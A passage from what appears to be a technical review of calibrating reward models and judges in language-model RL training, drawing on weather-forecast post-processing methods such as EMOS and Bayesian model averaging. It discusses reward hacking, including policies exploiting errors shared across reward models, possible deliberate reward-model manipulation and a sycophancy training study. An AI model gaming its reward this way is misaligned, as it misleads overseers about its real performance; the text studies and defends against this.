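| Random | – | – | – | 72.8% |
| No training | – | – | – | 72.2% |

The first judge scored the policy's answers slightly too low throughout the 100 steps. The main evidence against drift is that this gap stayed steady, because the ECE pools all the steps and can't show change between them.

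Labels are necessary to tell whether longer answers are a sign of hacking. Under the first judge, the average MATH500 answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. The policy trained on the answer key lengthened its answers almost as much, to 1,049 tokens, so the extra length was probably useful reasoning.

The policy trained on the first judge did as well as the one trained on the answer key, and 4 points better than the one trained on random rewards. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the judge's scores and not from reinforcement learning in general. Halving the calibration error brought no clear benefit, since the policies trained on the two judges differed by only 1.3 points (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 3.1, p = 0.16).

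One reason may be that in 57 per cent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and the policy could learn little from either judge's scores on those groups. In groups with only one right answer, the first judge gave that answer the top score 59 per cent of the time and the softmax judge 52 per cent. The judges therefore differed in discrimination as well as calibration. No run used the first judge without its Platt correction, so the experiment does not show what recalibration contributed.

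The results come from one seed, one small policy, one subject and a short run. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, and the policy may have been too weak to find the judge's flaws. Both researchers work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, but the company has released the judge publicly, so others can repeat the test.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

Calibration held up less well when the prompts changed. In a separate 50-step run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. As mentioned earlier, the judge's average probability in this run was 0.28, but only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. The ECE was 0.11, the same as the gap, so nearly all of the error was overestimation.

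Optimisation probably did not cause this error, because the judge accepted 9 to 10 per cent of wrong answers throughout the run. A likelier cause is the difference in base rates, since 36 per cent of the answers used for calibration were correct, compared with 17 per cent on the hard problems. If the judge's scores for right answers and for wrong answers were distributed as before, correcting for this difference would require lowering every log-odds by about 1, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.27. A difference in base rates could also explain the slight undervaluation in the main run, where the policy was probably right much more than 36 per cent of the time.

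The policy trained on the hard problems scored 74.1 per cent on MATH500, and one trained on the same problems with the answer key scored 75.3 per cent, a difference too small to be conclusive. The first policy's reward also gave partial credit for correct early steps. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than between the 1 and 0 given by the answer key.

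Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the judge on about 100 labelled hard answers. In an offline test, refitting on 100 labelled programming answers lowered the judge's ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090, but they have not yet trained a policy with a refitted judge. A refit would probably remove the average overestimate, but it would also lower the scores of right answers, so it might not widen the gap between right and wrong answers that the policy learns from. The judge recognised only 65 per cent of the right answers at a threshold of 0.5, and part of this shortfall is a failure of discrimination.

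### How the true reward rises and then falls

The classic measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold score, which served as the true reward.

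They describe the results with two formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold score is approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model and the method (this β is not the KL coefficient). With reinforcement learning, the formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain has disappeared by the time d is e times as large, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. With best-of-n, the gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence.

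The researchers link α to effects like the winner's curse, which remove a fairly constant share of every gain in score, and β mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. A correction fitted to the starting policy's outputs can account for the first kind of error, but it is based on little data about the second, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

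The researchers recalibrated their reward models only after the runs, rescaling the scores to fit the gold model's preferences so that they could compare the curves. The study therefore does not test recalibration as a remedy. The researchers expected the timing to have no effect on the policies. This agrees with the algebra given earlier, because most of their runs had no KL penalty, and without one the scale of the reward does not change which policy is best.

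"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" offers some evidence that a larger policy does not exploit a reward model faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between the proxy and gold scores. But the researchers compared only two sizes, both GPT-3 models, and they warn that more capable policies might deliberately manipulate the reward model.

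### New labels in every round

In iterated RLHF, developers collect new labels on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and optimise again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that dividing a run into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. The gold score's peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the starting policy. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up.

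In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million. In place of human judges, a reward model with seven billion parameters supplied comparisons for 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains shrank from round to round and began to level off after about three rounds.

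Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but the pooled set had both newer labels and more of them, so this result does not show how much each helped. However, a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first one, which was trained on the same number. Labels from an optimised policy were therefore more useful than labels from the starting policy, as in the envelope sampling experiments.

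The most reliable procedure also restarted the policy from its original weights in each round. The previous round's policy was used only to produce outputs for labelling, so each round in effect corrected the reward model before a new training run. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover. Rounds short enough to stop before the peak might have avoided this, since the scaling study's prediction is based on dividing a fixed total distance among the rounds.

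Averages did not capture all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the learned and gold scores, after standardising them so that rewards that rank policies identically counted as equal. In every round, the mismatch fell at first and then rose again at high KL divergence. Shifting or rescaling all the scores could not have removed this mismatch, because the standardisation already accounts for both.

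Retraining the reward model also gives the policy some influence over its future reward, because the policy's outputs become the next training data. *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this feedback loop as a game between the policy and the reward model. It shows that standard iterated RLHF does not account for the policy's influence on the reward model's future parameters, which leads to what the paper calls alignment collapse.

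### Adapting the reward model without new labels

Two methods try to keep the reward model accurate for the current policy without collecting more labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimisation as covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves their relation to the true outcomes intact. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, so the best fit for the starting policy's outputs differs from the best fit for a later policy's, even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs.

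Their remedy retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, but weights each pair by how much likelier the current policy is to produce it:

w = [π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x)] / [π₀(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x)]

In a toy task with two-dimensional actions, these weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO levelled off early. For language models the ratios vary enormously because each is a product over many tokens, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. With that exponent, a pair that has become a million times likelier counts at most 1.4 per cent more than before, so the reweighting almost disappears.

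The policies still improved. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the average win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9 per cent with ordinary PPO to 73.6 per cent with three stages of the new method. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting policy, which lets the policy move further. In a single-seed test of the components, ordinary PPO won 59.6 per cent of comparisons, PPO with only the new KL reference won 67.5 per cent, and the full method with two stages won 68.6 per cent. Nearly all of the gain in that test therefore came from the new KL reference rather than from correcting the reward model. Weakening the original KL penalty also helped, but not as much.

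Ackermann and colleagues also found that keeping each reward model for 100,000 training samples worked better than replacing it after 25,000 or 50,000. They think this is because the value head starts afresh with each new reward model and gives poor advantage estimates until it has adapted. Each correction to the reward can therefore recreate the problem of a wrong initial value head. A small Platt adjustment would disturb the value head less than a newly trained reward model would, but it would still change the returns the value head has to predict.

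The other method, DIAL, trains the reward model to represent the policy's new outputs the same way it represents labelled outputs. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, add a second output head that learns to measure the distance between the two sets of representations. They then train the model to shrink that distance while still fitting the labelled preferences.

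Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during PPO on 227 prompts, some of which the policy should answer and some of which it should refuse. After every pass through the prompts, they adapted the reward model to the latest responses. Over three seeds, the true reward, meaning how accurately the policy complied or refused, rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was also higher on held-out prompts. They did not measure the calibration of the scores.

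Unlabelled outputs can show that the policy has changed, but not whether it has improved. If the policy has found an exploit, making its representation resemble that of good answers would hide the difference between them. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related risk, that the model can match the two sets through a shortcut without carrying over the right preferences. DIAL could therefore help with harmless changes of style or subject and still fail against reward hacking.

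### Correcting once or repeatedly

The label costs in this table come from the experiments above.

| Method | Labels before training | New labels later | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Platt fit, then a frozen judge | 1,024 answers | None | Very small |
| Refit when the prompts change | 1,024 answers | About 100 per new type of prompt | Very small |
| Iterated RLHF | 1,000 comparisons | 1,000 per further round | A new reward model and policy run per round |
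| Reweighted comparisons | About 278,000 comparisons | None | A new reward model and value head per stage |
| DIAL | The original comparisons | None | Adversarial training after every pass |

The label counts are not directly comparable, because the Platt fit adjusts a judge that already works, while the comparisons in the third and fourth rows train a reward model on its task from scratch. Larger reward models supplied the labels in those two rows, and human labels would cost far more.

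One correction was enough in the run with a large judge, a small policy and 100 steps. It would probably not have been enough in the iterated RLHF experiments, where the reward model was about a sixth of the policy's size and the mismatch grew with KL divergence. The outcomes may differ because of the reward model's strength relative to the policy and how far the policy moved during training, though the studies also differ in task and type of reward.

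A developer could also start with one correction and check it at intervals. Five checks of 200 labelled outputs each would use about as many labels as the original Platt fit, and could detect a change of roughly 0.05 in the gap from one check to the next. If the gap grows but the score still ranks outputs well, refitting the correction may be enough. If the score has become worse at ranking outputs for the same prompt, the developer needs to improve the reward model or stop training earlier. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure in a training run.

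### Loss of calibration in the policy's own confidence

"Loss of calibration" can also refer to the policy's confidence in its own answers. Researchers measure this by comparing that confidence with the policy's accuracy, without using the reward model's scores. Either kind of miscalibration can occur alone, but one can also cause the other. For example, reward models that favoured confident language made policies overstate their certainty.

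*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) studied the second kind. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps on a deliberately wrong reward. The model received +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 more for confident wording. The reward followed a fixed rule, so it could not drift. Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option.

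Calibration did not collapse, despite the title. The ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The untrained model had often resisted the planted answers, and Sahoo suggests that this limited the effect. The test also measured the probabilities behind the answers, whereas the reward more directly targeted the confidence that the model expressed in words.

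A correction fitted on 200 labelled questions adjusts the probabilities of all four options together. It reduced the ECE to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.060 for the untrained model. The correction makes the reported probabilities more accurate, but it does not change the reward or what the policy has learned from it.

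## How weather services correct their forecasts

For more than fifty years, weather services have used past observations to correct their models' forecasts, a practice meteorologists call post-processing. The standard methods adjust both the forecast value and its stated uncertainty. They can work with about 40 days of past forecasts, but several years of data usually give better results, in most cases even after the forecast model has changed. The same methods also improve forecasts from machine-learning models.

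### Why raw forecasts need correction

A conventional forecast model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how that state will change. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) traces forecast errors to the starting estimate, to conditions at the edge of the model's region, and to the model itself, which represents processes smaller than its grid cells poorly or not at all. Some of these errors recur. A model whose coarse terrain places a valley town too high will usually forecast temperatures there that are too low.

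Weather services estimate uncertainty by running a forecast model several times from slightly different starting states, and sometimes with different physics. The runs, called an ensemble, should differ more when the weather is harder to predict. But an ensemble usually varies only some of the possible sources of error, so its forecasts tend to be too close together.

*Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) reports how often the observed weather fell between the lowest and highest forecasts of a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest of North America. If the ensemble were calibrated, the observation would be equally likely to take any of six positions among the five ordered forecasts. Four of those positions lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so the observation would fall in that range 66.7 per cent of the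 time. For forecasts 48 hours ahead, it did so only 54 per cent of the time for sea-level pressure and 29 per cent for temperature.

### How meteorologists judge a forecast

Meteorologists aim to make forecast distributions as sharp, or narrow, as possible while keeping them calibrated, so that forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues showed this on the same ensemble in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005). They fitted a normal distribution to recent pressure observations without using the weather model. The distribution's two-thirds interval contained 67.0 per cent of later observations, almost exactly the right share, but was 11.8 millibars wide. Their corrected ensemble had nearly the same coverage with an interval of 4.7 millibars.

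A rank histogram shows whether an ensemble is calibrated. It counts how often the observation ranks lowest, second lowest and so on among the ensemble's forecasts. The histogram of a calibrated ensemble is roughly flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, the histogram is U-shaped, because the observation often falls outside the range of the forecasts. Combining places where the forecast is too warm with places where it is too cold also produces a U shape, so forecasters need to check for local bias before concluding that the ensemble is too narrow.

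Forecast errors tend to be larger when an ensemble's members disagree more, a pattern called the spread-skill relation. For pressure, Gneiting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between the ensemble's variance and the squared error of its mean. An ensemble can therefore be too narrow on average and still help forecasters judge which forecasts to trust.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures calibration and sharpness together. If F(t) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most t, and y is the observed value, then

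CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(t) − 1{t ≥ y}]² dt

where 1{t ≥ y} equals 1 if t is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold t, the squared term is the Brier score for the event "at most t", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds. Lower is better. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity itself, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral becomes

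CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the forecast mean is 10°C and the temperature turns out to be 12°C. The CRPS is 1.72 with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.20 with a standard deviation of 2, and 1.67 with a standard deviation of 6. It therefore penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution.

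### Regression on past forecasts

The simplest correction is a mean shift applied to every member of the ensemble, which leaves the spread unchanged. Model output statistics (MOS), which Glahn and Lowry described in 1972, goes further and fits a regression of observations on the model's past forecasts:

observation = a + b × forecast + error

With a = 2 and b = 0.8, MOS changes a forecast of 20°C to 18°C and a forecast of 5°C to 6°C. It can therefore correct forecasts that are too extreme as well as those that are too high or too low. An older method fitted its regression to observations alone, so it could not learn a particular model's errors.

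The error term in an ordinary regression has the same variance every day, so MOS ignores the information in the ensemble's spread. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting and colleagues introduced, makes the variance depend on the spread. In its simplest form, the forecast is a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)
variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

where c and d cannot be negative. With a = 1, b = 0.9, c = 1 and d = 1.5, an ensemble with a mean of 20°C and a variance of 2 gives a corrected mean of 19°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The coefficients are also informative. Stockdale (2024), in *Post-Processing of Ensemble Forecasts*, a training lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that a strong spread-skill relation gives c near 0 and d near 1, while a weak one gives d near 0.

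The original version gives each ensemble member its own weight, which makes sense when the members come from different sources. If they differ only by random perturbations, their average is enough. On the Pacific Northwest ensemble, which took its starting states from several weather centres, using only the average worsened the scores by up to 7 per cent.

Fitting EMOS means finding the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS on past cases. Gneiting and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood, the more traditional criterion, but it produced intervals that were too wide. They attribute this to its heavy penalty for rare large errors. For temperature, the interval meant to contain two-thirds of observations contained 72.7 per cent under maximum likelihood and 68.6 per cent when they minimised the CRPS.

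The table shows their results for 48-hour forecasts over 39 days in spring 2000. They fitted the corrections on the 40 most recent days with data. Coverage is the share of observations inside the two-thirds interval and should be 66.7 per cent.

| Forecast | Pressure: coverage / CRPS | Temperature: coverage / CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 53.9% / 1.61 | 28.7% / 2.07 |
| Each member corrected by its own regression | 40.7% / 1.66 | 31.1% / 1.89 |
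| EMOS | 65.9% / 1.39 | 68.6% / 1.61 |

EMOS lowered the CRPS by 14 per cent for pressure and 22 per cent for temperature compared with the raw ensemble. For temperature, correcting the members separately had already reduced the average error of the ensemble mean to 2.28 degrees, and EMOS only reduced it to 2.23, so most of EMOS's further gain in CRPS came from a more realistic spread. For pressure, correcting the members separately narrowed an ensemble that was already too narrow.

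EMOS sometimes narrows the forecast. In 28 per cent of the pressure forecasts, its interval was narrower than the range of the raw ensemble. For one forecast at Hope Airport in British Columbia, the ensemble spanned 13.1 millibars and the EMOS interval 4.6. Over the preceding 40 days, the ensemble's spread had been a poor predictor of its error, so the fitted d was zero and the spread that day did not affect the width of the EMOS interval.

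The test covered one region and one season, but ECMWF later tried several calibration methods and got the best results from EMOS for every weather variable it tested. Wind speed and rainfall need other distributions, because wind speed cannot be negative and rainfall is often exactly zero. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lerch, 2017) describes versions of EMOS that use a truncated normal or log-normal distribution for wind and a censored distribution, which can assign a positive probability to zero, for rain.

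More elaborate successors can do better. Jobst (2024), in *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, tested several on temperature forecasts at 280 German stations. A mixture of distributions performed only slightly better than a single one. The best method, by a clear margin, combined the mixture with an algorithm that selects useful predictors, including forecasts of other weather variables.

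### A distribution for each member

Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which Raftery and colleagues adapted to weather ensembles, places a separate distribution around each member's corrected forecast and takes a weighted average:

p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + w₂g₂(y) + … + w_K g_K(y)

Here gₖ is a normal distribution centred on aₖ + bₖ × (forecast k), with the same standard deviation σ for every member. The weight wₖ is the estimated probability that member k is the best, and the weights add up to one.

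The fit starts with a regression for each member. An iterative algorithm then estimates the probability that each member was the best in each past case, and uses those probabilities to update the weights and σ. It repeats these two steps until the estimates converge. A final search adjusts σ to minimise the CRPS.

BMA also explains how an ensemble can be informative and too narrow at the same time. The variance of the forecast is

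total variance = variance between the members' corrected forecasts + σ²

The raw ensemble shows only the first term. That term makes the spread track the error, but leaving out σ² understates the uncertainty.

For temperature forecasts in the Pacific Northwest, the mean forecast from Bayesian model averaging had a root-mean-square error 8 per cent lower than that of the ensemble mean. The method's 90 per cent intervals were 66 per cent shorter than intervals based on past weather alone.

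Unlike EMOS with a normal distribution, BMA can produce a forecast with two peaks. For one day at Packwood, Washington, two ensemble members forecast about 284 kelvins and the other three about 291. A single normal distribution centred on their average would peak near 288, which no member had forecast. The observation fell outside the ensemble's range, so the distribution also needed to extend beyond that range.

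### Methods without a fixed distribution

Quantile regression predicts chosen percentiles directly, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume a normal or any other distribution. To fit the 90th percentile, it uses a loss of 0.9 per degree when the observation is above the prediction and 0.1 per degree when it is below. The total loss is lowest when about 10 per cent of observations are above the prediction. Averaging this loss over all percentiles and doubling it gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

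Percentiles fitted separately can cross, so the 80th might come out above the 90th. Vannitsem and colleagues note that sorting them or adding constraints to the fit solves this. Extreme percentiles are harder to estimate because few past observations lie beyond them.

Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, assume only that a higher forecast should go with a distribution shifted towards higher outcomes. With a single forecast as input, isotonic distributional regression (IDR) is equivalent to ordinary isotonic regression at every threshold. Suppose forecasts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 millimetres of rain preceded actual totals of 0, 3, 2 and 5 millimetres. The total was at most 2 millimetres after the first and third forecasts. The probability of a total that low must not rise as the forecast rises, so IDR pools the two middle cases and gives probabilities of 1,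 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Repeating this at every threshold gives a full distribution for each forecast.

Henzi and colleagues prove that exactly one solution minimises the CRPS under this constraint, and that it is also optimal for a broad class of other scores. The solution is calibrated on the data used to fit it, though this does not guarantee calibration on new data. The user only has to choose how to order the inputs when there are several. On ECMWF rainfall forecasts, IDR was competitive with versions of EMOS and BMA designed for rain.

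Most of these methods correct each place and time separately, which can destroy realistic patterns across a map. A common remedy, ensemble copula coupling, draws new values from each corrected distribution and assigns them to the ensemble members in their original rank order. The member that was warmest in one town stays warmest there, so its map keeps roughly the same pattern. This works only if the raw ensemble's patterns were realistic.

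### When the forecast model changes

A correction learned from one version of a model may not suit the next version. The simplest response is to refit the correction every day on a sliding window of the most recent cases. Gneiting and colleagues compared windows of 19 to 62 days for pressure forecasts. Errors fell sharply as the window lengthened to about 30 days, stayed level until about 45, and then rose slowly, probably because the model's biases change with the seasons.

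A weather service can also run its new model on past dates. These reforecasts provide many years of training data that reflect the current model's errors, but they use computing time that could be used for a better model. To save computing time, ECMWF ran them in 2024 with only 11 members, twice a week. In a 2012 study by Hamill of rainfall forecasts for the United States, cited by Stockdale, correcting ECMWF's forecasts with reforecasts improved them more than correcting a combined forecast from several centres with the most recent 30 days of data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data, because the combined forecast was already better for light rain before correction.

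Without reforecasts, a service has to choose between a little recent data and a lot of older data. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compares four ways of making this choice for ECMWF temperature forecasts at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland.

| Training data for each station and forecast time | Cases per fit | CRPS compared with the 40-day window |
|---|---|---|
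| Last 40 days | 40 | – |
| Last 40 days, with only a small adjustment to the previous day's coefficients | 40 | Little gain in lowlands, worse in the Alps |
| Last 40 days, plus 81 days around the same date in up to four earlier years | Up to 364 | About 3–5% better |
| Four full years, with coefficients that vary smoothly over the year | About 1,460 | About 3–5% better |

With only 40 cases, the coefficients fluctuated from day to day. More data made them more stable, and this mattered more than keeping the data recent.

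Lang and colleagues also tested the methods across a change in March 2016, when ECMWF gave its model a finer grid. At stations in the plains and foothills, both multi-year methods kept their advantage for the next two years. The smooth seasonal method did so even though the researchers had fitted it entirely to the old model and did not update it. The 40-day window still did worse, although after the first few weeks it contained only forecasts from the new model.

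In the Alps, the multi-year methods lost their advantage after the change. A finer grid alters the height of the model's mountains, and dry air cools by about 1°C for every 100 metres of height, so the new model probably had different temperature biases there. The multi-year methods regained their lead once the training data included some forecasts from the new model. Old data is therefore useful after a model change only if the errors stay mostly the same. Lang and colleagues caution that other model changes could give different results.

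Vannitsem and colleagues describe two further options. A correction can include the model version as a predictor, so that it can still use old data while allowing for a shift in the errors. Researchers have also tried to calculate the effect of a model change from a simplified, linear version of the model, which might avoid the need to run a full set of reforecasts.

### Forecasts from machine-learning models

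ECMWF began running a machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS is more accurate than the centre's physical model for the vast majority of variables and forecast times. By 2026 the centre was running both physical and machine-learning ensembles, according to *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026). That paper still lists ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) among the most widely used corrections.

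Post-processing carries over easily from one weather model to another because it needs only pairs of forecasts and observations, not the model's equations. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*. They applied the bureau's existing correction system, designed for physical models, to the AI model AIFS without changing any settings.

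The system first removes the average error of the past 30 days at each grid point and forecast time. It then converts the forecast into probabilities of exceeding a series of thresholds, such as 20°C. For each threshold, it sorts the past 30 days' probabilities into seven bins, compares each bin's average with how often the threshold was exceeded, and joins the resulting points with straight lines to form a correction curve.

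The system improved AIFS's forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind speed about as much as it improved those of ECMWF's physical models. The test covered 569 weather stations over about 16 weeks in 2024. In some cases the corrected forecast was as accurate as a raw forecast made more than a day later. AIFS produced only a single forecast, but after correction its probabilities for temperature and dew point were about as good as those from the corrected physical ensemble for the first few days. Some of the improvement came from adding local detail, such as the height of the terrain, to a coarse forecast.

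Some bias remained. The system learned its corrections from a gridded estimate of past weather, which has its own biases, but was tested against station readings. A correction can only align forecasts with the reference used to fit it.

Trotta and colleagues also describe earlier work by Bülte and colleagues on Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model from Huawei. A method based on IDR turned the model's single forecasts into distributions that were at least as accurate as ECMWF's raw ensemble for the first few days. A neural network given the same task did not do significantly better than the IDR method. For ensembles, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses EMOS as a baseline correction for two machine-learning models and one hybrid model.

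### Why the corrections work

Weather services have unusually good data for this task. They can soon compare every forecast with an observation, and weather stations record the temperature regardless of what was forecast. The Pacific Northwest study had 56,489 temperature observations from 102 days. Errors at neighbouring stations are related, so the observations amount to fewer independent cases, but they still provide a broad sample with little extra work.

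Lowering tomorrow's forecast from 20°C to 18°C has no effect on tomorrow's temperature, so a correction does not change the conditions in which it will be used. Forecast errors do change with the seasons and with model upgrades, but seasons recur, and services know when they upgrade and can test a new version on past data before using it.

The raw forecast must contain useful information too. As Vannitsem and colleagues stress, post-processing cannot correct a forecast that went wrong because of a poor starting estimate. Rare events are difficult even with good inputs. A 40-day window may contain no heatwave, and some decision-tree methods cannot predict values outside the range of their training observations. For such events, a long record that spans several model versions may be more useful than a short one from the current model.

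## Forecast corrections applied to reward and value estimates

No published study appears to have corrected a reward model or value head with EMOS or Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and then trained a policy on the result. Researchers have tested related methods separately, finding that ensembles of reward models can reduce reward hacking and that small labelled samples can recalibrate predictions of success. EMOS and BMA would probably miss any error that all the reward models share. They look better suited to value heads, because training provides an actual return to compare with every prediction.

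### An EMOS correction for four reward models

Suppose a developer has four reward models that differ only in their random seed, and true-reward labels for a sample of the starting policy's answers. EMOS would fit four coefficients to the labelled answers and turn each answer's four scores into a normal distribution for its true reward. With invented coefficients, the correction might be

mean = −0.2 + 0.8 × (average score)
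variance = 0.10 + 3 × (variance of the four scores)

The table compares an ordinary answer with one that exploits an error common to all four models.

| | Ordinary answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Average score | 1.30 | 1.95 |
| Corrected mean | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| Corrected standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 per cent quantile | 0.20 | 0.94 |

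The exploit still scores higher than the ordinary answer after the correction. With β at 0.2, training to the optimum would multiply the exploit's odds relative to the ordinary answer by 26 using the average score and by 13 using the corrected mean. Raising β to 0.25 would have the same effect as the correction, because the corrected mean is the average score shifted and rescaled. GRPO in its original form would cancel the correction.

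EMOS adds a calibrated spread, but ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward and ignores the spread. To use it, the developer would have to train on a cautious estimate such as the 10 per cent quantile, which the true reward should fall below only one time in ten. In this example, using the quantile makes the problem worse. The four models agree closely about the exploit, so switching to the quantile lowers its estimated reward less than the ordinary answer's, and training would multiply the exploit's odds by 41. A true reward of −1 for the exploit would lie about seven standard deviations below the forecast.

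Versions of EMOS that weight each model separately can change the ranking. BMA can too, because its mean is a weighted average of separately corrected scores. Both methods give less weight to a model that proves unreliable when compared with the labels. No set of positive weights helps when every model overrates the same answer. Adding predictors such as answer length to the regression might help, but only if the labelled sample contains examples of the exploit.

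### Cautious scores from reward-model ensembles

Researchers have trained policies on ensembles with a simpler, unfitted penalty for disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgement. The five reward models had 44 million parameters each in the main runs, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

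With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by up to 75 per cent when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious scores did not.

Under PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without visibly lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. This is good evidence that the cautious scores do more than change the reward's scale, since a developer could not get the same benefit by tuning β. Both scores can also reverse the order of two answers.

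Using the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. In the EMOS example, the lowest scores are 1.0 and 1.9, so this rule would also choose the exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles beat single reward models, but several kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

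Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has tried to reduce it. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) has the members share one network, with a separate output layer or a small set of added weights for each. It also tests a lower confidence bound, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate added weights were less prone to reward hacking than those with only separate output layers. Sharing more of the network saves compute but probably makes members more likely to make the same errors.

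### Fitting the weights to labelled answers

Wang and colleagues come closer to a weather-style correction, because they fit the weights of an ensemble to a small labelled sample. Their method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), scores an answer by a weighted sum over several models:

score = ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ωₘsₘ

Each s is either a reward or the log-probability that a language model gives to the answer. The algorithm samples candidate answers to 200 questions, checks which are correct, and adjusts the weights to make the selected answers correct as often as possible. EMOS would instead adjust the weights to make the forecast as accurate as possible across all the candidates, including those that would never be selected.

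On school math problems, the researchers pooled four small language models and used one of them to generate the candidates. With Gemma-3-1B as the generator, choosing the candidate with the highest weighted score gave 62.8 per cent accuracy, against 59.4 per cent for the best uncalibrated selection rule. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, calibration brought no gain, with 84.3 per cent accuracy against 84.5 per cent for the best uncalibrated rule.

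The weights can also be negative. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, Wang and colleagues paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could adjust. When the reward model was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, its fitted weight turned negative, and it became useful for identifying wrong answers. Labels can therefore reveal an error that agreement between models would hide, at least if the error is common enough to appear in the sample.

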